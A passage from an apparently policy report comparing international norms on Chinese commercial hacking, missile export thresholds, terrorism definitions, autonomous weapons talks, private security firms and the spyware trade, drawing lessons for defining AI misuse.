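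The monthly figures include ongoing intrusions as well as new ones. The 262 compromises over 40 months average fewer than seven a month, so a month with more than 70 must include many that began earlier. The monthly count could therefore fall because victims were removing hackers from their networks, as well as because there were fewer new intrusions. The figures for the last few months may also be too low, since victims can take a long time to notice an intrusion.

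FireEye's data was incomplete. The company acknowledged that its coverage varied by region with its customer base, but it thought the data represented Chinese activity reasonably well. Its report of a shrinking threat is more credible because it sold protection against hackers and had little commercial reason to announce a decline.

A more serious problem is that FireEye counted break-ins whether or not the hackers took anything, while the pledge banned commercial theft. Its count also included break-ins at government bodies. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms connected with semiconductors, but FireEye saw no theft. Another group spent months up to March 2016 gathering files on navigational software at an American technology company, probably to take them. That might have been a breach of the pledge or ordinary military espionage. The study is good evidence that Chinese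 groups were breaking into far fewer of the networks FireEye could see, but weaker evidence that they were stealing less for commercial purposes.

The timing also weakens the case that the pledge caused the decline, because FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity fell further just before Xi's visit, possibly to avoid bad publicity. News reports of the study differed in emphasis. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) led with security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping its word, whereas Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, stressed that the fall had begun a year before the accord.

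### Why the intrusions fell

The dates rule out some explanations for the start of the decline, though a later event could still have deepened or prolonged it.

| Possible cause | Date | Early enough to start the fall in mid-2014? |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's campaign against corruption | From about January 2013 | Yes |
| Indictment of five officers | May 2014 | Yes |
| US order allowing sanctions | April 2015 | No |
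| The pledge | September 2015 | No |
| Reorganisation of China's armed forces | December 2015 | No |

The indictments fit the timing best. American officials said in late 2015 that the Chinese military had cut back its economic espionage after the indictments, according to China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016), a repost of a press report. But Xi was also tightening his control over the military. His corruption campaign went after officials who used state resources for their own ends, and FireEye expected the campaign to reduce unauthorised hacking. Sanger reports that American intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's explanation. Both pressures were at work in 2014, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

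The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it probably helps explain both the drop before the summit and the pledge itself. The reorganisation in December 2015 raised the status of China's cyber forces within the military and may have interrupted their work in early 2016, when FireEye's count was lowest.

Alternatively, the hackers may just have become harder to detect, which would lower the count without any drop in theft. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW that China was not necessarily "packing up and going home" but recalculating how to use cyber espionage. The Council on Foreign Relations goes further and argues that Beijing always meant to continue commercial espionage and "just intended to stop getting caught". FireEye's evidence on this is mixed. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, and some of the new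 ones were better at avoiding detection. Another changed nothing for two years while it broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. FireEye found no coordinated change of method across the groups, so better concealment is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

One hacking group appeared to stop attacking American organisations but went on to compromise others in Taiwan, India and Japan. The pledge protects companies of any nationality, so stealing a Japanese firm's designs for a Chinese competitor would also break it. If the shift in targets was deliberate, the group was avoiding American retaliation rather than following the norm.

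Most likely, American pressure and Xi's reforms started the decline and the pledge at most helped sustain it. FireEye's data can't show what would have happened without the pledge.

### Findings of violation and China's denials

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was continuing a policy, more than a decade old, of hacking American firms for commercial information. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told CyberScoop that this looked like the first official statement that the agreement was not holding. Earlier ones had accused China only of exploiting the grey area.

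The finding was part of a case for tariffs, so the administration had a reason to state it strongly. It also blurred the pledge's distinction between theft that benefits companies, which the pledge covers, and theft that benefits the military, which it does not. In his memorandum ordering action, printed in the Federal Register (2018), President Trump said the intrusions supported China's scientific advancement, "military modernization, and economic development".

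When Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA) was asked that November whether China was violating the agreement, he replied, "We think they are," according to Reuters. He said the matter was "not black and white", but that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the deal. He also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says* reports him saying that China's behaviour had eroded over the previous year. The NSA did not depend on FireEye's customers for its information, so his remarks give some independent support for a real fall in attacks, followed by a partial return.

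China denied any role in the attacks, Asia Times reports. Its commerce ministry had already called the American investigation "irresponsible" and "not objective", according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). Beijing did not defend commercial theft as legitimate but, as with the UN norms, this is only weak evidence that it accepts the rule.

Even a well-supported accusation may not establish whether a government broke the pledge. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an accusation that hackers targeted Trimble, a maker of satellite positioning systems, "for the purpose of commercial advantage and private financial gain". The pledge covers theft for that purpose, but the quoted words don't establish whether the Chinese government knowingly supported the hackers.

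By then the penalty had become a weaker deterrent. Tax Notes' *China's Unfair Trade Practices Continue, U.S. Finds* reports that in September 2018 the United States put additional tariffs on about $200 billion of Chinese imports because of a broad dispute over technology and intellectual property. China could not have expected to escape these tariffs just by restraining its hackers, so they gave it no reason to keep its promise. They can't fully explain the return of hacking, however, since Joyce dated the worsening to the previous year, before most of the tariffs were imposed.

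### Why agreement was possible

Obama had been raising commercial hacking with Xi since their first summit in 2013. By September 2015, China had more to lose by refusing him. The United States had already indicted Chinese officers, which made further penalties credible, and the sanctions order was ready to use. Both measures required US officials to identify the people or organisations responsible, and the indictments showed that they could sometimes do so.

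The narrow definition made it easier for the two countries to agree. A ban on all cyber espionage would have required both to give up spying they considered essential, and neither would have signed it. The pledge was still specific enough for the United States to complain about breaches.

The pledge was also easier to carry out than a norm on AI misuse would be. Private companies were the victims and supplied much of the evidence, but the main offenders were thought to work for a government, which could order them to stop. The government's control had limits, though. FireEye thought the 72 groups it studied included contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals as well as soldiers, and it doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and asked only that China not sponsor such hackers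 and that it help enforce the law against them.

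## Defining the threat in missile, terrorism and autonomous weapons talks

The 2015 pledge banned theft for a particular purpose, which investigators often could not determine. Diplomats had already faced this problem in talks on missiles and terrorism, and they have faced it again in talks on autonomous weapons. They handled it differently each time, with very different results.

### A number for missiles

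In April 1987 the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of shared guidelines on exporting missiles and the equipment needed to make them. It is not a treaty. Each member (there are now 35) puts the common list of controlled items into its own export law and decides for itself whether to license a sale. Companies that make rocket motors and guidance systems therefore needed a licence from their home state, and selling without one was a crime, even though the companies never had to sign anything themselves.

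The strictest part of the list, Category I, covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with major parts such as rocket stages. The founders chose 500 kg as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km as a distance that would matter in a war between close neighbours. Members promise a "strong presumption" against exporting Category I items and rule out exporting the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive items, many with civilian uses, which members may export after checking each case.

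The two numbers have to be read together, because a missile flies further with a lighter load. In the early 1990s the United States accused China of supplying Pakistan with the M-11, a missile advertised as carrying 800 kg for about 280 km. China argued that this was below the limit. Take an invented missile of about that size, with 700 kg of structure and 2,300 kg of fuel. Its speed when the fuel runs out is roughly

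speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel) − losses

and its range is roughly the square of that speed divided by 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the exhaust leaves at 2,200 m/s and the missile loses 400 m/s to gravity and air resistance.

| Payload | Mass with fuel | Mass without fuel | Speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,800 kg | 1,500 kg | 1,645 m/s | 276 km |
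| 500 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,200 kg | 1,955 m/s | 390 km |

The seller can truthfully advertise a range of 276 km, but a buyer who fits a lighter warhead has a Category I missile. Under the guidelines, members should therefore take into account the trade-off between range and payload. In 1994 China accepted the same reading and promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles with the "inherent capability" to carry 500 kg for 300 km.

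A test based on purpose would have depended on the buyer's word, because much the same rocket can launch satellites or warheads. Every buyer would say satellites, and an exporter who wants the contract has a reason to believe it. Engineers from rival countries can do the calculation above and get the same answer without agreeing about anyone's intentions. The founders also gave up little, since the rule restricted their exports but not their own arsenals. Since 1993 members have also applied a purpose test as a backstop. They presume against exporting any missile, whatever its range and payload, if they judge that the buyer means to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

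### What the missile rule achieved

Supporters of the regime usually point to Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing with help from European companies. Parts became harder to get after the companies' governments tightened their export controls. Egypt withdrew around 1989 under American pressure, and Argentina cancelled the project in 1991 and joined the regime two years later. Argentina was also short of money and wanted better relations with Washington, so the regime wasn't the only cause. But the project depended on suppliers in member states, where export controls have the most effect.

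The Missile Technology Control Regime's export controls had much less effect on countries that could build missiles themselves or buy them elsewhere. North Korea, which never joined the regime, developed missiles from Soviet designs and sold them or their technology to Iran and Pakistan. India built long-range missiles despite the controls and joined the regime in 2016.

China said in the early 1990s that it would follow the guidelines, and in 2002 it published an export control list much like the regime's. It applied to join in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, have not admitted it, partly because of doubts about its control over exporters. A voluntary rule can evidently influence a country outside the group that wrote it. However, China has no vote on changes to the list, and the United States has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese companies for missile-related sales.

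The regime is a group of supplier states, so in 2002 a much larger group launched the Hague Code of Conduct, which any state can join and more than 140 have. Members promise restraint in developing ballistic missiles, give notice before launching missiles or space rockets, and report on their policies each year. The code is mainly meant to build confidence, because a neighbour that expects a test is less likely to mistake it for an attack. It sets no range or payload and does not cover cruise missiles or drones. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined.

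### How drones strained the threshold

The founders of the MTCR included unmanned aircraft because they were thinking of cruise missiles and target drones. Later, reusable military drones crossed the same range and payload thresholds. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry well over 500 kg for more than 1,000 km, so it fell into Category I even though it is slower than an airliner and returns to base. While American companies struggled to get export licences, Chinese companies sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

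The United States proposed looser treatment for slow drones, but the members did not reach consensus. In July 2020 it announced that it would act alone and treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. Most cruise missiles fly faster than that, so they stayed in Category I. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft, which the regime does not cover. These decisions by a powerful member changed what the common text meant in practice, although the text itself stayed the same.

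The Category I threshold was too strict for the Reaper but too loose for the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities by the thousand. The Shahed carries a warhead of about 50 kg, a tenth of the Category I payload, for well over 1,000 km. The founders had a single nuclear warhead in mind, whereas cheap drones do their damage by being launched in large numbers. Computing-power thresholds for AI models could become just as poor a fit as the technology changes.

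### Terrorism: agreeing on acts but not on the word

A numerical threshold cannot separate terrorism from other violence. India proposed a comprehensive UN convention in 1996, and a committee began detailed work on it in 2000. Delegations nearly agreed on the core definition, which was roughly killing, seriously injuring or causing major damage to intimidate a population or compel a government, but they could not agree on whom to exclude from it.

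One dispute was over national liberation struggles. The draft left the acts of "armed forces" during an armed conflict to the law of war. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim states, wanted it to say "the parties" instead and to mention foreign occupation. A Palestinian armed group that bombed an Israeli army post, for example, would be a party to the conflict, but many governments would deny that it counts as armed forces. They could call the bombing terrorism under the draft's wording, but under the Organisation's wording only the law of war would apply.

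The other dispute was over state forces outside armed conflict. The draft excluded soldiers' official duties if other international law governed them. The Islamic states wanted to exclude those duties only if the soldiers obeyed that law, so an unlawful killing by soldiers might count as terrorism. Governments with troops abroad would not accept this. Either wording could have classified some government's soldiers or allies as terrorists, and the convention is still unfinished.

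Meanwhile, states agreed on a series of treaties covering particular acts. Under the 1970 convention on hijacking, anyone on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully seizes it by force or threat commits an offence. The country where the hijacker is found must extradite him or refer the case to its own prosecutors, whatever the motive. Later treaties covered hostage-taking (1979), bombings of public places (1997), terrorist financing (1999) and nuclear terrorism (2005).

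Listing acts worked because a government could condemn an act such as hijacking, which threatened its own citizens too, without condemning a movement it regarded as freedom fighters. Each treaty also risked less than a general definition would, since a bad compromise on hijacking would affect only hijacking. The bombings treaty even contains an exception for armed forces similar to the one that stalled the comprehensive convention. Some disagreement remained, though. When Pakistan joined the bombings treaty in 2002, it declared that the treaty did not apply to struggles for self-determination, and several governments objected.

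A list of offences also tends to reflect past attacks. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 committed a listed offence when they seized the aircraft, but states did not make it a separate offence to use an airliner as a weapon until a 2010 treaty.

The lack of a general definition had a cost of its own. After those attacks the Security Council ordered every state to criminalise terrorism without telling them what it was. Governments wrote their own definitions, and some made them broad enough to jail journalists and political opponents. In October 2004, a month after the school siege at Beslan in Russia, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1566, which contains a working description. An act has to meet three conditions:

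- the person intends to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages;
- the purpose is to spread terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation;
- the act is already an offence under the existing terrorism treaties.

A protester who blocks a motorway to force a change in climate policy is trying to compel a government, but meets neither of the other conditions. The third condition relied on acts that states had already listed, so the Council could use the word "terrorism" without reopening the argument about its meaning. But the Council did not require governments to adopt the description in their own laws, so the broad definitions survived.

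### Autonomous weapons: agreeing on the description

A lethal autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that picks and attacks a target without a person choosing it. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They set up an expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told it to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A state could therefore help write the text without accepting that it would become a treaty.

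The group's Dutch chair revised a draft, the "rolling text", from session to session. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The experts called this a characterisation rather than a definition, and left room to change it or to exclude some types of system later.

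A Russian drone attack in July 2026 shows where the wording gets difficult. The drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times investigation, which found that people directed the drone towards the station and its software then picked the exact target, probably some propane tanks. A Ukrainian lawyer could argue that the drone selected and engaged a target by itself, and a Russian lawyer could reply that people selected the station and the software only aimed. The text does not specify how exact the human choice must be. The wreckage also contained a small Nvidia computer, and describing the finished weapon does little to settle what a company that makes such parts should do.

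The experts' final report, adopted in early September 2026, described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "operating together" and dropped the words about functional integration. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that this broadened the description. A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they might well be operating together. The chair said the new words meant the same as the old ones and that delegations were less likely to interpret them in different ways.

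Sari also worries about the word "capable". In a network of sensors and software, the component that finds a target may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the word could make each component part of an autonomous weapon because it might contribute. Even an image-analysis model that a private company sells to an army for intelligence work could become part of a weapon once somebody connects it to one. Governments had similar trouble when they tried to define intrusion software by what it does. The International Committee of the Red Cross was happier with the approach. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the draft just before the final session, calls the characterisation "workable and principled".

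The talks produced less agreement on what rules should apply to weapons that met the description. The December 2025 draft prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, but using such weapons is already unlawful. The UN norm on critical infrastructure has the same weakness. The Red Cross wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and to keep requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

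Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text lacks those requirements and any reference to design and development. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation, but IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a similar account from the Washington Post, in which the two countries also got a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI removed. The final text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. The military powers probably found a broad description easier to accept because so few obligations depended on it.

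### The review conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority of its membership. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by Peru's ambassador for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in a General Assembly committee. The Red Cross described the resolution as a call to negotiate.

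None of this could overcome a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night of the conference in Geneva. On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol". This became a "protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, but an Associated Press report published in Mint, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, gives the same outcome.

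The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement" and says a binding treaty is still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that the parties had never before agreed to develop an instrument, but any one of them can still block it in 2028.

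### Three techniques of definition

These talks and the 2015 pledge point to three ways of defining a threat. A measurable threshold sets a number, as the MTCR does. A list of acts names specific conduct, as the terrorism treaties do. A general purpose test covers anything meant for a forbidden end, whatever form it takes. The best-known example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry, and their types and amounts fit those purposes. A newly invented poison is therefore covered at once. The autonomous weapons text describes a function without giving a number and relies on the general law of war to determine which uses are wrong, so it doesn't fit any of the three exactly.

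Applied to the criminal who uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, the techniques would work as follows:

| Technique | What an investigator would have to show | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable threshold | The model scored above a set level on a hacking test | He used a weaker model, or several together |
| List of acts | He used AI to disrupt a hospital | He attacked a water company, which is not on the list |
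| General purpose test | He meant to cause serious harm | He claims that he was testing the hospital's security |

A threshold also gives companies a reason to build just below it. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, slightly under both MTCR thresholds. States can update a list more easily than they can agree on a general term, but each addition needs another negotiation. A purpose test has no such gaps, but the parties must agree on which purposes are legitimate and then prove what somebody intended. Governments failed to agree on legitimate purposes when they tried to define terrorism, and they struggled to prove intent in commercial hacking.

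Negotiators can also combine techniques, requiring a case to meet two tests or either one. Resolution 1566 covers an act only if it has a forbidden purpose and appears in an existing treaty, which keeps the description narrow and made it acceptable to all 15 members of the Council. Under the MTCR, governments presume against a sale if the missile exceeds the numerical limits or the buyer has a forbidden purpose. This covers more cases, but each exporting government must judge the buyer's intentions for itself.

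## Private security firms and sellers of hacking tools

In private security and commercial hacking, governments have tried voluntary norms for companies as well as states. Under the missile regime, governments controlled companies through export licences and never asked them for promises.

### Nisour Square and the Montreux Document

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, opened fire on traffic in Nisour Square in Baghdad. They killed 17 civilians by Iraq's count, or 14 according to American prosecutors. Iraq could not try them because the American-led occupation authority had given foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi law. The guards argued that American law did not cover them because the relevant statute applied to contractors supporting the military, and they worked for diplomats. A jury in Washington convicted four of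 them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020.

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had begun talks about such firms in early 2006, and the killings made the subject urgent. In September 2008, 17 governments finished the Montreux Document. They included the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)*. One part of the document restates existing law, and the other lists about 70 good practices. It was easy to join because it answers legal questions "without creating new obligations", as the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) puts it in its summary, *The Montreux Document*.

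The document divides responsibility among three states, though some legal duties, such as prosecuting the gravest war crimes, apply to all three. This approach could also be tried on AI companies.

| State | At Nisour Square | Examples of what it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting state, which hires the firm | United States | Check the firm's record, write rules of conduct into the contract, and keep tasks that the law reserves for officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp |
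| Territorial state, where the firm works | Iraq | Require licences to operate and to carry weapons |
| Home state, where the firm is based or registered | United States | License the sale of security services abroad and make sure its courts can try crimes committed there |

The United States had two of the three roles at Nisour Square, but the roles are often split among three states. Aegis Defence Services, a British company that worked for the Pentagon in Iraq, moved its holding company to Switzerland in 2010. Switzerland had promoted the Montreux Document but had no federal law on firms like Aegis. In FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, a Swiss official says the company's arrival added impetus for a law. Since 2015, Swiss-based firms have had to declare security work abroad to the government and may not take a direct part in fighting.

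Sixty-one states and three international organisations (the EU, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe) now support the document. A government joins by writing to the Swiss foreign ministry, so the number of supporters is weak evidence of what governments do afterwards. Five years after the document was adopted, a critical study described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shadow Report Launch* found "significant and ongoing challenges" in carrying it out. DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises governments on security forces, told Swissinfo that weak national regulation was still the main problem.

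### A code for the companies

In November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. They promised to vet and train their guards, report incidents and give outsiders a way to complain. The code allows guards to use firearms only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to stop a crime that gravely threatens life. Under that rule, guards may not shoot a driver who fails to stop for a convoy unless they have good reason to think he is attacking.

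At first, companies could sign the International Code of Conduct without agreeing to inspections, and more than 700 had signed by 2013. That year governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which charges dues and monitors its members. Only about 135 companies joined at the start, though the rest may have had reasons other than monitoring for staying out.

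To become certified, a company hires an independent auditor to test its management against a recognised standard. The association then reviews the result along with evidence on human rights. Firms that can't yet meet the standard may join at a lower level. ICoCA's *Q1* (2026), the minutes of an April board meeting, lists 189 companies, with more than half of the members and affiliates certified. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) reports that company membership has grown by nearly 18 per cent a year since 2022. Government membership has grown more slowly, from three in 2017 to ten, and the association's staff admitted to the board that years of effort to recruit more had brought limited results.

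Anyone can complain to ICoCA about a company. The association can suspend or expel members, but it can't fine them or order them to compensate victims. It has received 57 complaints since it began work, of which 19 alleged a breach of the code. Only 23 of the 57 concerned member companies, and ICoCA had no authority over the firms in the other 34. Fifty-seven complaints is very few for an industry that works in some of the world's most dangerous places. Members may be behaving well, but it is at least as likely that people harmed by guards have never heard of the association. Many of the complaints concern unpaid wages and other labour disputes, which suggests that guards know more about the procedure than the public does.

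### Why companies joined

The US State Department hires embassy guards through contracts worth billions of dollars. In 2013 it said it expected to require bidders for the next main contract to belong to the association. The Pentagon already required its security contractors to meet a related management standard, and Britain and Switzerland made similar demands. Companies that wanted this work therefore had a commercial reason to accept inspections.

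That reason can be put as a simple inequality. A firm that cares only about profit joins when

value of the contracts it would otherwise lose × profit margin > yearly cost of complying

Suppose audits, training and dues cost a firm $300,000 a year and it keeps 8 per cent of its revenue as profit. It will join the code if it would otherwise lose more than $3.75 million a year in contracts. One large embassy contract would be enough. A firm that guards shopping centres would lose no contracts by staying out, because the centres' owners never ask about the code.

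The association's staff told its board that tender requirements had driven most of the growth, notably in Iraq and Somalia, and that clients accounted for about 90 per cent of market demand. Private clients can have the same effect. Every security company on the TotalEnergies-led East African Crude Oil Pipeline has to belong to the association. Some firms at the lower level never seek certification because their clients don't ask for it.

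It is harder to show that the code made guards less violent. Soon after Nisour Square, three years before the code existed, the State Department put its own agents in the convoys and cameras in the vehicles. Iraq ended the contractors' immunity in 2009. Any improvement in Baghdad is partly due to these measures. Certified companies can also pass work to smaller subcontractors, and the board has made closer oversight of this a priority.

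### Wagner and other firms outside the market

Wagner, a Russian company that fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and several other African countries, did not need a certificate to get business. Its main customers were Russia, which has not joined the Montreux Document, and governments such as those of Mali and the Central African Republic. These customers wanted soldiers more than embassy guards, and some paid partly in mining rights. According to UN investigators, Malian troops and foreign fighters, widely identified as Wagner's, killed at least 500 people in Moura, Mali, in March 2022.

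Russia was Wagner's home state and its largest client, so the Montreux Document's division of responsibilities offered no independent check. Private military companies were formally illegal in Russia, which helped the government deny any connection to Wagner until President Putin said in 2023 that the state had fully funded it. American sanctions did not stop Wagner's operations. The Russian government took control only after Wagner mutinied in June 2023, then moved much of its African business to a force under the defence ministry.

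The texts also have gaps that better clients would not fill. DCAF told Swissinfo that no international norm forbids private companies from taking a direct part in hostilities, and that the Montreux Document does not address the state whose citizens a foreign firm recruits. Uganda, which ICoCA calls the largest exporter of security personnel, is one such state. A UN working group is discussing a new international instrument, but DCAF reports that some governments at the group's April 2026 session worried it could conflict with their existing obligations or national law.

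### The control on "intrusion software"

Governments first tried to restrain the trade in hacking tools through export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that now has 42 members, works like the missile regime, but its lists cover many kinds of weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013, after reports that European spyware had helped governments in the Middle East to pursue dissidents, the members added controls relating to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that does two things:

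- it avoids detection by monitoring tools, or defeats a device's protective measures;
- it extracts or changes data, or alters how a program runs so that the program follows outside instructions.

The members placed export controls on the products for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and on the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because a traveller with an infected laptop might then have been exporting it.

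Security researchers need much of the same technology. Suppose an engineer in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's browser. To prove the flaw matters, she writes a short program that gets past the browser's defences and runs her own instructions. Her program meets both parts of the definition, and her explanation of how to build it could count as controlled technology. Under a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in May 2015, she might have needed a licence to send that explanation to the people who had to fix the browser.

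Researchers and companies sent the Commerce Department more than 250 comments on its rule, most of them hostile. HP withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal risk. The department shelved the rule, and American negotiators took the issue back to the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2017 its members exempted technology that people share for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The United States did not issue its revised rule until 2021, eight years after the original control.

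Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control agreement, tried to define the software they wanted to control by how it works. But an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) works the same way for a researcher as for a spy, so they had to add exemptions based on purpose. Even under the improved wording, the exporter's home state still decided whether to allow each sale. Israel, which is not a member but follows the agreement's control list, licensed exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware can take over a phone without its owner touching anything. Some of the buyers used it against journalists and political opponents.

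### The Pall Mall Process

In February 2024, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London to deal with the whole market for hacking tools. The first meeting's declaration introduced the term "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", roughly the tools and services that companies sell for breaking into or interfering with computer systems. The term includes spyware, exploits and hackers for hire, but not tools that governments build for themselves. Defining these capabilities by who sells them avoids the technical trouble at Wassenaar. But the definition also covers many legitimate businesses, such as firms that clients pay to test their defences, so the governments needed a second definition to separate good uses from bad ones.

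*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) defines "irresponsible use" as use that threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace, either without appropriate safeguards and oversight or in a way that conflicts with international law or the UN cyber norms. The definition is subject to "due regard to domestic law where relevant".

Suppose police put spyware on a reporter's phone to find her source, with a judge's approval and under a national security law that allows it. The police can cite the judge and the law, but the reporter can cite another passage, under which nobody should use these tools to violate freedom of expression. The definition does not establish who is right. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) quotes Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, who says there is much debate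 about what each criterion means in practice. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, makes the more basic complaint that the process normalises spyware by anticipating its use.

The code's practical advice is better than its definition. Under the code, governments should consider the risk of repression before licensing an export, and limit each licence to a named user and a lawful purpose. They should consider excluding badly behaved vendors from public contracts, identify ways to impose travel bans and financial restrictions, help victims, and try to keep former government hackers from selling their skills irresponsibly. But 17 of the 47 listed practices begin with the word "exploring", and a government can explore an option for years without acting on it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins* notes that the code does not prohibit buying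 high-risk spyware. It also warns that controls on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing, which would repeat the mistake of 2013.

The French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025) says that 45 states and international organisations attended the April 2025 conference that produced the code. Twenty-one states signed at first, according to CyberScoop's *Voluntary ‘Pall Mall Process’ seeks to curb spyware abuses*. The United States joined later that month, and the total is now 27. Supporters include Italy, where some vendors are based, and Greece, Hungary and Poland, which have had major spyware scandals. Israel and India, both important bases for vendors, are not taking part, and Paulus calls Spain's absence "striking". British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought these tools, so most buyers have not signed.

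Paulus defends the small group. She argues that earlier cyber initiatives attracted many states but achieved little, whereas this one focuses on a narrow problem, and that drafting the code started debates inside governments that had not had them before. She also thinks that the code is a mere "declaration of intent" without an accountability mechanism, and doubts that governments would accept such a mechanism for a capability they consider important to their security.

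### The industry guidelines of November 2026

The 2025 code was for governments, but on 11 November 2026, at the third conference, 14 governments endorsed separate guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, a Greek news report, summarises the main points. Companies should check their customers' identity and ownership, and their contracts should forbid resale without approval. They should also monitor how customers use the tools, investigate complaints, and suspend or end a customer's service when there are credible signs of serious abuse.

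Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that the guidelines carry no penalties and ask companies only to "consider" remedies for victims. He expects any pressure to comply to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. Governments, rather than industry bodies, endorsed the guidelines, so the vendors have promised nothing. By contrast, private security companies signed their industry's code themselves and later accepted inspections.

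Support among states shrank too. Only 12 of the 27 governments behind the 2025 code endorsed the guidelines at the conference, along with the Bahamas and Costa Rica. Endorsers included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, but not Greece. Martin could not establish why the other 15 governments behind the code did not endorse them, and some may need more time.

The text was a compromise. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that civil society groups had asked for mandatory kill switches that would let vendors disable their products after a sale. Such a switch would matter more than most of the vetting, because a customer may be respectable when it signs the contract and start spying on the opposition a year later. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that the final version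 gave more weight to human rights than earlier drafts did. She also said there was no clear way to track what governments were doing under either text.

### Blacklists, visa bans and court cases

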